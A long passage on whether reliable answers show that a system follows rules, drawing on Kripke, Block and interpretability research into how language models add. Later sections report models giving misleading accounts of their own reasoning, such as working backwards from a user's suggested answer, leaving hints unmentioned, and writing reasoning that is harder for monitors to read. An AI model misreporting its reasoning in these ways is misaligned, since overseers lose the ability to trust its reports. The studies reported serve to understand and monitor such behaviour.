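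The equations of planetary motion are close to what Turing called laws of behaviour, as opposed to rules of conduct, which people can consciously act on. He thought that the only way to find laws of behaviour was to look for them, and that a failed search would not prove there were none. To show how badly a search could fail, he wrote a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its reply to a new number from its earlier replies. Observers could not find the rule that the program followed, whereas with the adding model they have a rule that fits but don't know whether the model follows it.

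Dreyfus thought Turing's phrase "laws of behaviour" was ambiguous. It may mean only that behaviour is orderly, or that someone could write the laws as a computer program that reproduces the behaviour. The second claim is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

The inference from reliability to rules requires a category between Quine's two. A model that is rule-based in the strict sense must actually carry out its procedure, but need not be able to state it. Quine found a similar idea in the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that speakers have rules implicitly in mind. He did not reject it outright, but he asked what evidence could show that a speaker was implicitly following one of two grammars that allow the same sentences. The sentences can't show this, but Quine suggested that other dispositions might, such as which ways of transforming a sentence the speaker accepts. King writes in *Quine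 and Chomsky* that most people think Chomsky answered these criticisms, but King disagrees.

Quine's problem is easier for a language model in one respect, because researchers can inspect the network, change part of it and see how the answers change. Asking the model how it added is less useful. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025), a philosophy teacher's blog post, points out that a model's written working is just more output. A model could recite the rule for carrying perfectly and still add another way.

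### Plus and quus

The best-known puzzle about rules is also about addition. Saul Kripke published it in 1982 as his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out in detail. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic replies that they should have said 5, because in the past they did not mean plus by "+" at all. They meant quus, which works like this:

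x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Both 12 plus 10 and 12 quus 10 are 22, and both 56 plus 56 and 56 quus 56 are 112. Every sum this person has done so far fits both functions, which give different answers for 68 and 57. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that this person had been adding and not "quadding".

They might say that they are going on as before, but what they did before fits both rules. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's admission that "I gave myself only a finite number of examples". They might say that they learned to add by counting marbles, but the sceptic can give "count" an equally odd meaning. Or they might say that they were disposed to answer 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke had three objections to this. A person's dispositions are finite, since nobody lives long enough to add numbers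 with trillions of digits. People are also disposed to make certain mistakes, and the disposition doesn't make those answers correct. And a disposition determines only what someone will say, not what they ought to say if they mean plus.

The sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus. This is a claim about what meaning is, so more evidence would not help. The sceptic already allows perfect memory and any fact about the person's mind or behaviour. Kripke responds by appealing to the community, in which we say that someone means plus when their answers agree with ours often enough. If the sceptical argument works, it applies to people as well as machines, so it gives no special reason to doubt that an AI follows rules.

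Even if the sceptic is wrong, the observer with the pocket calculator has left almost all sums untested. There are 8.1 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, and the observer has checked ten thousand of them, fewer than one in 800,000. Any procedure that gets those ten thousand right fits the record, whatever it does with the rest. Unlike the sceptic's problem, this one shrinks as more sums are checked. Typing in 68 + 57, for example, can distinguish plus from quus. If the calculator prints 125, it isn't computing quus, though it may still get other sums wrong.

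Real machines do go wrong like this. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits. In many of them, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits, gives −2,147,483,648, although every sum within the limit is right. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, report that Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 − 999,999,999,999,998. They also mention Intel's early Pentium processors, which got certain rare divisions wrong because five entries were missing from a table on the chip.

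Tanswell and Berg argue that because a language model learns from finitely many examples, it may have picked up a pattern that differs from the intended one in cases nobody has checked. For example, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof. They don't claim that the model would then be following a strange rule, or any rule. A random number generator could happen to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, which fits the rule "add 2", without following that rule. They conclude that even an arbitrarily reliable model gives only probabilistic support, which falls short of mathematical justification.

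One objection is that human colleagues also learned from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience has shown such deviations to be rare among them and easy to correct. They say language models are more like an alien intelligence and already respond in strange and arbitrary ways. This makes their argument empirical, since deviation is logically possible for both colleagues and models and what matters is how likely it is. Models have become far more reliable at mathematics since Tanswell and Berg wrote, which weakens the part of their case that rests on known errors. The part about shared biology still has some force. When a colleague adds correctly up to 10,000, we can also draw on what we know about how people add, but we know much less about how a network adds.

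*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs Kripke's version of the puzzle for machines from a 1984 lecture. Let "nultiplication" be multiplication for numbers below some N and zero for anything larger, where N is more than the number of particles in the visible universe. No calculator will ever receive numbers that large, so everything calculators actually do fits both functions. Saying that a calculator would multiply even those numbers if it never ran out of memory or broke doesn't by itself settle which function it computes, because a machine is broken only relative to some program that it ought to be running. The designers' intentions settle which program that is for a pocket calculator, but Kripke argued that physics alone would not settle it for an object that had just fallen from the sky.

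A trained model is somewhere between the two. People built and trained it, but nobody wrote an adding program for it to depart from. Its training may supply a standard of error instead. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe theories on which a history of selection gives part of a system its function, and that function determines what counts as an error. On such a theory, if training kept a component because it helped to produce correct sums, a wrong sum from that component is a malfunction. Step 4 of the argument then makes sense, because the standard of correctness belongs to the process as well as to the observer. But many different procedures could have the function of producing correct sums.

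### A machine with every answer stored

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that gives good answers without working anything out. English has finitely many words, so people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A very large team lists all the ones in which one party's remarks are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues in this way. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any good puns.

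Block also gave a more practical example, meant to refute the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. People who saw only his moves in one game would take him for a genius.

Block's machine is rule-based in one sense, since anyone can state the instruction "find the conversation and type the next line". But nobody could state the list that the instruction depends on, and someone who knew only the instruction could not predict a single reply. Similarly, a machine that looks up sums in a table is perfectly reliable within the table's range but carries out no procedure for adding.

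*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a clever enough examiner could detect this from the machine's answers. An examiner who knew where a table of sums ended could do so easily by asking for a sum just beyond it.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If the person had just ten sensible things to say at each of a hundred turns, the list would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. But someone asking how an actual system works can rule out explanations that require more storage than the system has. This is the best support for inferring rules from reliability.

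### Too many sums to store

There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which make about 8 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs. At four bytes per answer, a table of all the sums would take up 32 million gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and much of that space has to support everything else the model does.

Training doesn't fill even that space with stored answers. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorize some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited. Morris and colleagues, whose 2025 study they cite, put the limit at about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-type models. At that rate, a trillion weights could hold about 130 billion sums of 27 bits each, or one in every 60,000. If an observer picks a thousand pairs at random, the chance that any of their sums is stored is under 2%. So if the model gets all thousand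 right without a calculator, memory explains almost none of its success. The model must have compressed the task, using something the sums have in common to produce a huge number of answers from much less stored information.

This is a good argument. It rules out the lookup table without depending on any theory of meaning. It also makes a rule look likely, because the school method is one of the shortest ways to get every sum right, and a short method suits a network with limited capacity. Quus-like alternatives may be logically possible, but training would probably find the straightforward pattern first.

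Networks do sometimes learn the straightforward pattern when their training examples fit more than one. In "The keys are here", a learner could choose "are" to agree with the subject or with the nearest noun. The two rules give different verbs after "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular. According to Millière and Buckner, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which verbs stood next to their subjects, so both rules fitted every example. The models still chose the right verb when many words separated it from its subject.

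### Abilities that come together

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave a different argument for rules in 1988. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". A tourist with a phrasebook might know one of these sentences in a foreign language and not the other, but nobody knows their own language like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this pattern systematicity. To explain it, they proposed that the mind has separate symbols for Jerry, Paul and loving, and applies rules that depend on how the symbols are arranged, so a mind that can process one arrangement can also process the other.

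They used this to pose a dilemma for connectionists, researchers who model the mind with neural networks. Either a network is not systematic and is therefore a poor model of the mind, or it is systematic because it implements a system of symbols and rules, and the network is just the hardware. The second half of the dilemma would help the observer with the adding model. A model that can add 34957 and 70764 can presumably also add 43957 and 70764. If only symbols and rules could produce this pattern, reliability across the whole range would be evidence of rules.

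Connectionists replied that there was a third possibility. Paul Smolensky showed how a network could represent the parts of a sentence without keeping them separate. In a toy version, Jerry is the number 3, Paul is the number 5, the role of lover is the pair (1, 1), and the role of loved one is the pair (1, −1). Then "Jerry loves Paul" is 3 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1), which is (8, −2), and "Paul loves Jerry" is (8, 2). Neither number in (8, −2) stands for Jerry, but half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 5, so a later part of the network can still recover who loves whom. In larger networks, the parts can overlap so much that they can be recovered only roughly. On Smolensky's view, rules then describe the network approximately, much as Newton's laws describe a world that obeys quantum mechanics.

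Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that a symbol for Jerry isn't really present in such a pattern, so it can't cause anything. They also objected that a network could be systematic or unsystematic depending on its weights, whereas in people systematicity seems to be no accident. How serious this second objection is depends on how systematic people are, and they are not perfectly systematic.

Tests of current network designs have given mixed results. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are nearly perfect at using familiar words in new combinations. In 2022 Yao and Koller found that such networks failed almost completely at structures more deeply nested than any in their training. Two years later Wu, Qiu and colleagues traced much of this failure to quirks in the format of the test answers, and removing the quirks improved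 the networks' performance considerably. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages until it could infer the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy and made some of the same mistakes. Critics then found that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions of an action than its training included, although a classical rule for repeating an action would work as well for nine repetitions as for three.

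### The past tense

Researchers have debated the dispute most thoroughly over the English past tense. Most verbs add -ed, but common ones often don't. Young children tend to say "went" at first, then sometimes say "goed" for a while. In 1958 Jean Berko showed that children could also give the past tense of made-up verbs, such as "ricked" for "rick". They could not have memorized "ricked", so they seemed to be using a rule.

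In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small network that had no such rule. Its 460 input units represented the sounds of a verb in overlapping fragments, and each was connected to 460 output units that represented the past tense in the same way. They trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. The network began to treat irregular verbs as regular, as children do, and later recovered. It also produced correct past tenses for many verbs it had not been trained on. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that behaviour could fit the -ed rule, in Quine's sense, when no part of the network contained it.

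Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the childlike stage came from the sudden switch from ten verbs to 420, and that children's vocabulary makes no such jump. The network also made mistakes that children don't, such as "squakt" for "squatted" and "membled" for "mailed". It could have learned to say every word backwards about as easily as to add -ed, although no human language forms its past tense that way. Pinker and Prince thought that people use a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory, something like Rumelhart and McClelland's network, for irregular ones.

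In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a newer kind of network got nearly all regular verbs right, including ones it had never met. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that how well the same kind of network matched people's answers for made-up verbs varied from one training run to the next. Overall, it matched them less well than an older model built from explicit rules. Kirov and Cotterell's network had therefore overcome the objection about accuracy, but its accuracy had not shown that it formed the past tense as people do. The useful evidence in this debate came from made-up verbs and errors such as "goed" and "membled", since both theories predict correct forms such as "walked".

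Some people argued that networks could never master language, because language depends on rules and networks can't learn rules. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that language models are now fluent, so at least one of these premises is false. Either linguistic ability doesn't depend on following rules, or networks can learn the relevant rules, but we can't determine which from their fluency alone.

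### How much compression shows

A model that gets eight-digit sums right without storing them must contain some regularity. But to be rule-based in the strict sense, it needs a procedure short enough for a person to state, and the capacity argument shows only that the procedure fits into 2,000 gigabytes, or about two million books of text. A procedure can be shorter than a table of all the sums and still be far too long for anyone to state.

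For example, a program could add two eight-digit numbers by splitting each into four-digit halves and looking up the sum of each matching pair of halves in a table. The table would hold a second version of each entry for when there is a 1 to carry. It would have 200 million entries in all and take up about 3 billion bits, less than a thousandth of what a trillion-weight model could memorize on the estimate above. This program would get all 8 × 10¹⁵ sums right, but it is mostly a table, with a little of the school method to join the halves, and it cannot add nine-digit numbers.

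Even when the procedure is a short rule, it may not be the one that people use. For example, 17 and 25 can be added using only remainders. 17 leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, and 25 leaves 1, 0 and 4. Adding each pair and reducing the sums to remainders gives 0, 2 and 0, and 42 is the only whole number below 105 with those remainders. This method involves no carrying, and engineers have built computers that use it. Quus is also a short rule, only one line longer than addition, so a network that had compressed its task into quus would have saved nearly as much space as one that had learned to add. The capacity argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a network has stored billions of separate exceptions, but it gives almost no reason to rule out a single one.

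Mistakes can help separate these possibilities, as they did with the past tense. Someone who adds 17 and 25 and forgets to carry gets 32. Someone who uses remainders and gets a remainder of 3 instead of 2 when dividing by 5 ends up with 63. The wrong answer to Turing's sample sum likewise pointed to a forgotten carry. Reliability is therefore awkward evidence, because a system that performs better makes fewer mistakes to learn from.

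*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* cites a test in which o1-mini, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% right when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. The lower score is weak evidence that the model had not learned to multiply. Teachers pass nine-year-olds who can do the four-digit problems without asking them to do the larger ones, at which many would slip up or lose patience. Teachers also look at the child's working and give credit for the right method despite a few slips. A test score, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether a system follows a rule. Millière and Buckner explain this using an old distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence. A model can succeed because the test resembles its training data, or fail because of something unrelated to the ability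 being tested.

According to the post, a language model is always rule-based in the loosest sense, so the question is why its calculation gives the same results as a short rule, such as addition, for certain inputs. In 2025 the post's author thought that researchers could answer this only for small networks on toy problems, and that it was too early to say that language models can't learn certain rules. A year later, Millière and Buckner cited studies that had traced subject–verb agreement to particular groups of components inside language models.

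## What have researchers found inside networks that give reliable answers?

The studies that traced subject–verb agreement to particular components are part of interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out how the numbers inside a network produce its outputs.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads first copy information from one position in the text to another, for example from the "226" in "226 − 68 =" to the equals sign. Neurons then process the information at each position. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds its own fixed pattern to a running total in proportion to that number. Later layers read this total, and after the last layer the model turns it into scores for each possible next token.

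In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, a standard experiment in the field, to find which parts of a model do arithmetic. They ran the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored its activations. They then ran it on another, such as 226 − 68, but replaced a single component's activations with the stored ones. If the probability of the correct answer, 158, fell, or that of the first problem's answer, 38, rose, the component mattered. A set of components that together do a job is called a circuit. To check that they had found the whole circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, the circuit alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

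Without an intervention like this, a pattern inside a network is only weak evidence of how the network produces its answers. A researcher might find that the last digit of the answer can always be read from some layer's activations, even though no later layer uses that information. In Quine's terms, such a pattern would fit the behaviour without guiding it, and erasing it would not change the answer.

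### A rule that nobody taught

One of the most complete accounts of a mechanism is for a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, numbered 0 to 112. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and on theirs, 50 hours after 100 is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it got nearly all the others right.

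The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Its procedure goes like this:

1. Turn each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represent the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Add the two angles using school trigonometry, for example cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and lower if it isn't.
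4. Do this for several values of k and add up the scores.

The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one value, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five values count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

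Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. When they deleted the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Deleting all the other frequencies slightly improved its predictions. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

So step 5 of the argument is sometimes true. This network is rule-based in the strict sense, since its procedure can be written in four lines. But nobody programmed that procedure, and few people would guess it from a list of correct sums.

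The network's answers to the training sums also didn't show when it acquired the rule. It had memorized those sums by about the 1,400th pass and answered them all correctly from then on. Over the next 8,000 passes, it continued to do badly on sums it had not seen. But when Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies at successive points in this period and tested the network on the training sums, the deletion did more and more damage, because the network was gradually switching from memorized answers to trigonometry.

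The networks in this study switched from a table to a rule only when the researchers penalized large weights or applied some similar pressure during training. This is good evidence for part of the capacity argument, because pressure to economize did lead a network to adopt a rule. It also means that two networks with the same perfect record on the training sums can differ in whether they contain the rule, depending on a training setting the observer never sees.

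### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from general text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar mechanism in three open models with six to eight billion weights each. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

In all three models, the activations for a number include one part that grows steadily with the number and others that trace circles, repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 separates odd from even. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, so Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the models as storing numbers on a helix.

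To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with values calculated from the helix formula for a different number. At the most effective layer, this raised the score for the answer with the new number by 7.2 points on average. Transplanting the real activations raised it by 8.3 points, and using a formula made from powers of the number raised it by 3.1.

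Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through the model. Attention heads carry both helices to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They call this the clock algorithm, the name other researchers gave to the method in Nanda and colleagues' network. They could not find out exactly how the middle layers combine the two helices, but they suspect that these layers use the same trigonometric identities.

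The helix for the sum had less influence on the answers of Llama3.1-8B, the most reliable of the three models, than on those of the other two. Llama therefore matched the rule least well, while GPT-J matched it better even though it got a fifth of its sums wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark think a difference in how Llama's neurons work may explain this.

Four months earlier, Nikankin and colleagues had also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama models, and described what they found quite differently. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for arithmetic, and most of them responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the two numbers were the same. On 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they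 make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In a made-up example with only three heuristics, an answer that lies between 150 and 180, ends in 8 and is below 165 must be 158.

An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got many of the covered problems right because other heuristics supported the correct answer.

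A person could state any one of these heuristics, but the circuit for each operation includes 3,200 of these neurons, so it is hard to call the whole process rule-based in the strict sense. The list of heuristics doesn't make the model's errors easy to foresee either. Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't explain the errors. The neurons supported the correct answer less strongly on the problems it got wrong.

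The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of 10 will respond to every number with a particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify that as a heuristic. They regard such repeating patterns as one part of a larger mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several methods in the same model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes models as relying on heuristics to judge which of two quantities is larger, but it too accepts that exact calculation may exist alongside them.

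In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) followed up the work on heuristics by giving three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A shared core of neurons was active in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the core neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction. The copied activations may have carried the finished answer, so the experiment does not prove that the calculation itself was at fault. But the failed runs used neurons that could support the right answer, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the means to get it right.

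### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did a similar study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company was selling to the public, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of the model that replaces its neurons with a much larger number of units they call features, which are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, and they checked the results by changing features in the original model.

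When a network added 36 and 59, researchers found two paths working side by side. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum around 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5, which works like a single entry in an addition table. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

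When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in school. The tracing found no such step. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned separately how to add.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum. In one, a journal citation, the model had to work out the year of publication from the volume number. The feature therefore looks like general knowledge about addition rather than a memory of one particular sum. An observer who inferred from Claude's correct answers that it had a general method would be right, but the method is not the one taught in school.

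Lindsey and colleagues said this kind of tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples come from the cases where it worked.

### The same output from different mechanisms

Even networks trained on the same small task can solve it in different ways. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained many small networks on clock addition. Some used the clock algorithm, and others used one the researchers called the pizza. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes the pizza algorithm as "unfamiliar, but interpretable".

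Both algorithms begin by placing the two numbers on a circle. A pizza network then averages the two points, which gives the point halfway between them:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second bracket depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their halfway points on the same line through the centre of the circle, and the network can get the answer from the line, much as you can tell which slice of a pizza an olive is on. The first factor depends on the difference between the numbers. If the numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the halfway point is close to the centre and its line is hard to identify, so the network needs other frequencies to compensate. A clock network doesn't have this weakness. The two kinds of network can give identical answers, but a pizza network's margin of confidence varies with the difference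 between the numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that a single network can also contain several of these algorithms at once.

Not everyone accepts that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the remainder method that gives 42 for 17 + 25. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, as each remainder does, and the frequencies together identify the correct one. Both views can be right, because two networks can follow the same procedure at one level of description but carry it out through different steps. Anyone who claims to know the process from the outputs therefore has to say which level they mean.

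A 2025 study by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw almost identical pictures of a skull but work differently inside. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and gives its colour, so running it on every point produces a picture. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred the first network by repeatedly choosing which pictures to breed from. Kumar and colleagues trained the second in the usual way to draw the same skull. In the bred network, changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes and leave the rest alone. Changing a weight in the trained network usually distorts the whole picture, in ways that don't match any part of the skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same flaw, but networks that each draw a single picture are weak evidence for that.

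The same problem affects attempts to remove knowledge from models. Developers sometimes train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then test it with questions on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model can therefore fail the test even if it still contains the knowledge.

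### Taxi routes and planets

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without showing them a map. Given a start and a destination, the models produced directions that were nearly always valid, with each turn following a real street. Valid directions alone don't show that the models had worked out the street plan.

Vafa and colleagues tested this by comparing different routes to the same junction. Two taxis at the same junction with the same destination can take the same onward routes, however they got there, but the models often treated the two cases differently. When the researchers reconstructed the street plan that the models' directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran at impossible angles or passed over other streets.

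The researchers then made the models take detours by closing off turns the models had chosen. Vafa told *MIT News* that closing 1% of the possible streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. A driver with a correct map would have found another way round. But models trained on random journeys through the city handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes. Vafa and colleagues suggested that random journeys show a model more of the possible turns. Both kinds of model almost always gave valid turns on ordinary journeys, so this measure did not show which had the better map.

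In a similar study in 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. According to Newton's law, the pull between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the model's predictions were based on this law, it should have needed only a little extra training to calculate the force. After that training, it still got the forces wrong. The formula that best described its answers was nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

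Vafa and colleagues showed that the model made near-perfect predictions without learning a version of Newton's law that it could apply to a closely related question. The model may still have learned a rule. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model that had learned the shapes of orbits could predict positions very well without representing any forces. Or Newton's law might be present in a form that the extra training could not draw on.

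### Does a model's written reasoning reveal its process?

A model's account of how it works can be wrong, even though many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, for example, didn't match what it had done. Asking a model is therefore no substitute for tracing its activations, though it would be much easier. People's accounts of themselves have limits too, and Anthropic pointed out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

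Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case where the written working was misleading. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and told it they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. Inside the model, the suggested answer had influenced the choice of 0.8, which means Claude had worked backwards from 4 and presented the result as a calculation.

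Two studies from 2025 measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. In one, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

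Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions without planting hints. They asked models to compare two things, for example whether one place was further south than another, and then asked again with the two swapped. If a model answers yes both times, with a plausible argument each time, at least one argument must be a rationalization. They found such contradictions in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

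Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on Chen and colleagues' test and almost perfectly on Arcuschin and colleagues' test. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which they knew that a hint had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted only contradictions, so their test misses rationalizations that are consistent. Neither figure is the share of a model's reasoning that misrepresents its process, and nobody has a good way to measure that for ordinary questions.

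Written reasoning is a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to get there. A model that cannot multiply two long numbers in one pass has to write down partial results, and its later tokens depend on them. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that on tasks that required written steps, models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps.

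Newer models have less need to write out their steps. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So as models become more reliable, their written reasoning may reveal less about how they reach their answers.

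A model may be unable to report on some of its own processing. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's researchers described Claude in July 2026 as having a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of much more automatic processing. If adding two small numbers is part of that automatic processing, that would explain why Claude could do it but could not describe how.

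### Are single neurons easier to understand than people thought?

The observer with the pocket calculator has a better case than the research of a few years ago suggested. Interpretability researchers then thought that most neurons were hard to interpret because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers graded how interpretable the neurons in a small language model were on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The leading explanation was that networks have more concepts than neurons, so unrelated concepts have to share neurons.

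*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata published in October 2026, argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find some of the original examples. The essay examined Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, and estimated that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" never appear side by side. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

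Others have tested parts of this view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits of the specially trained features that researchers had been using instead.

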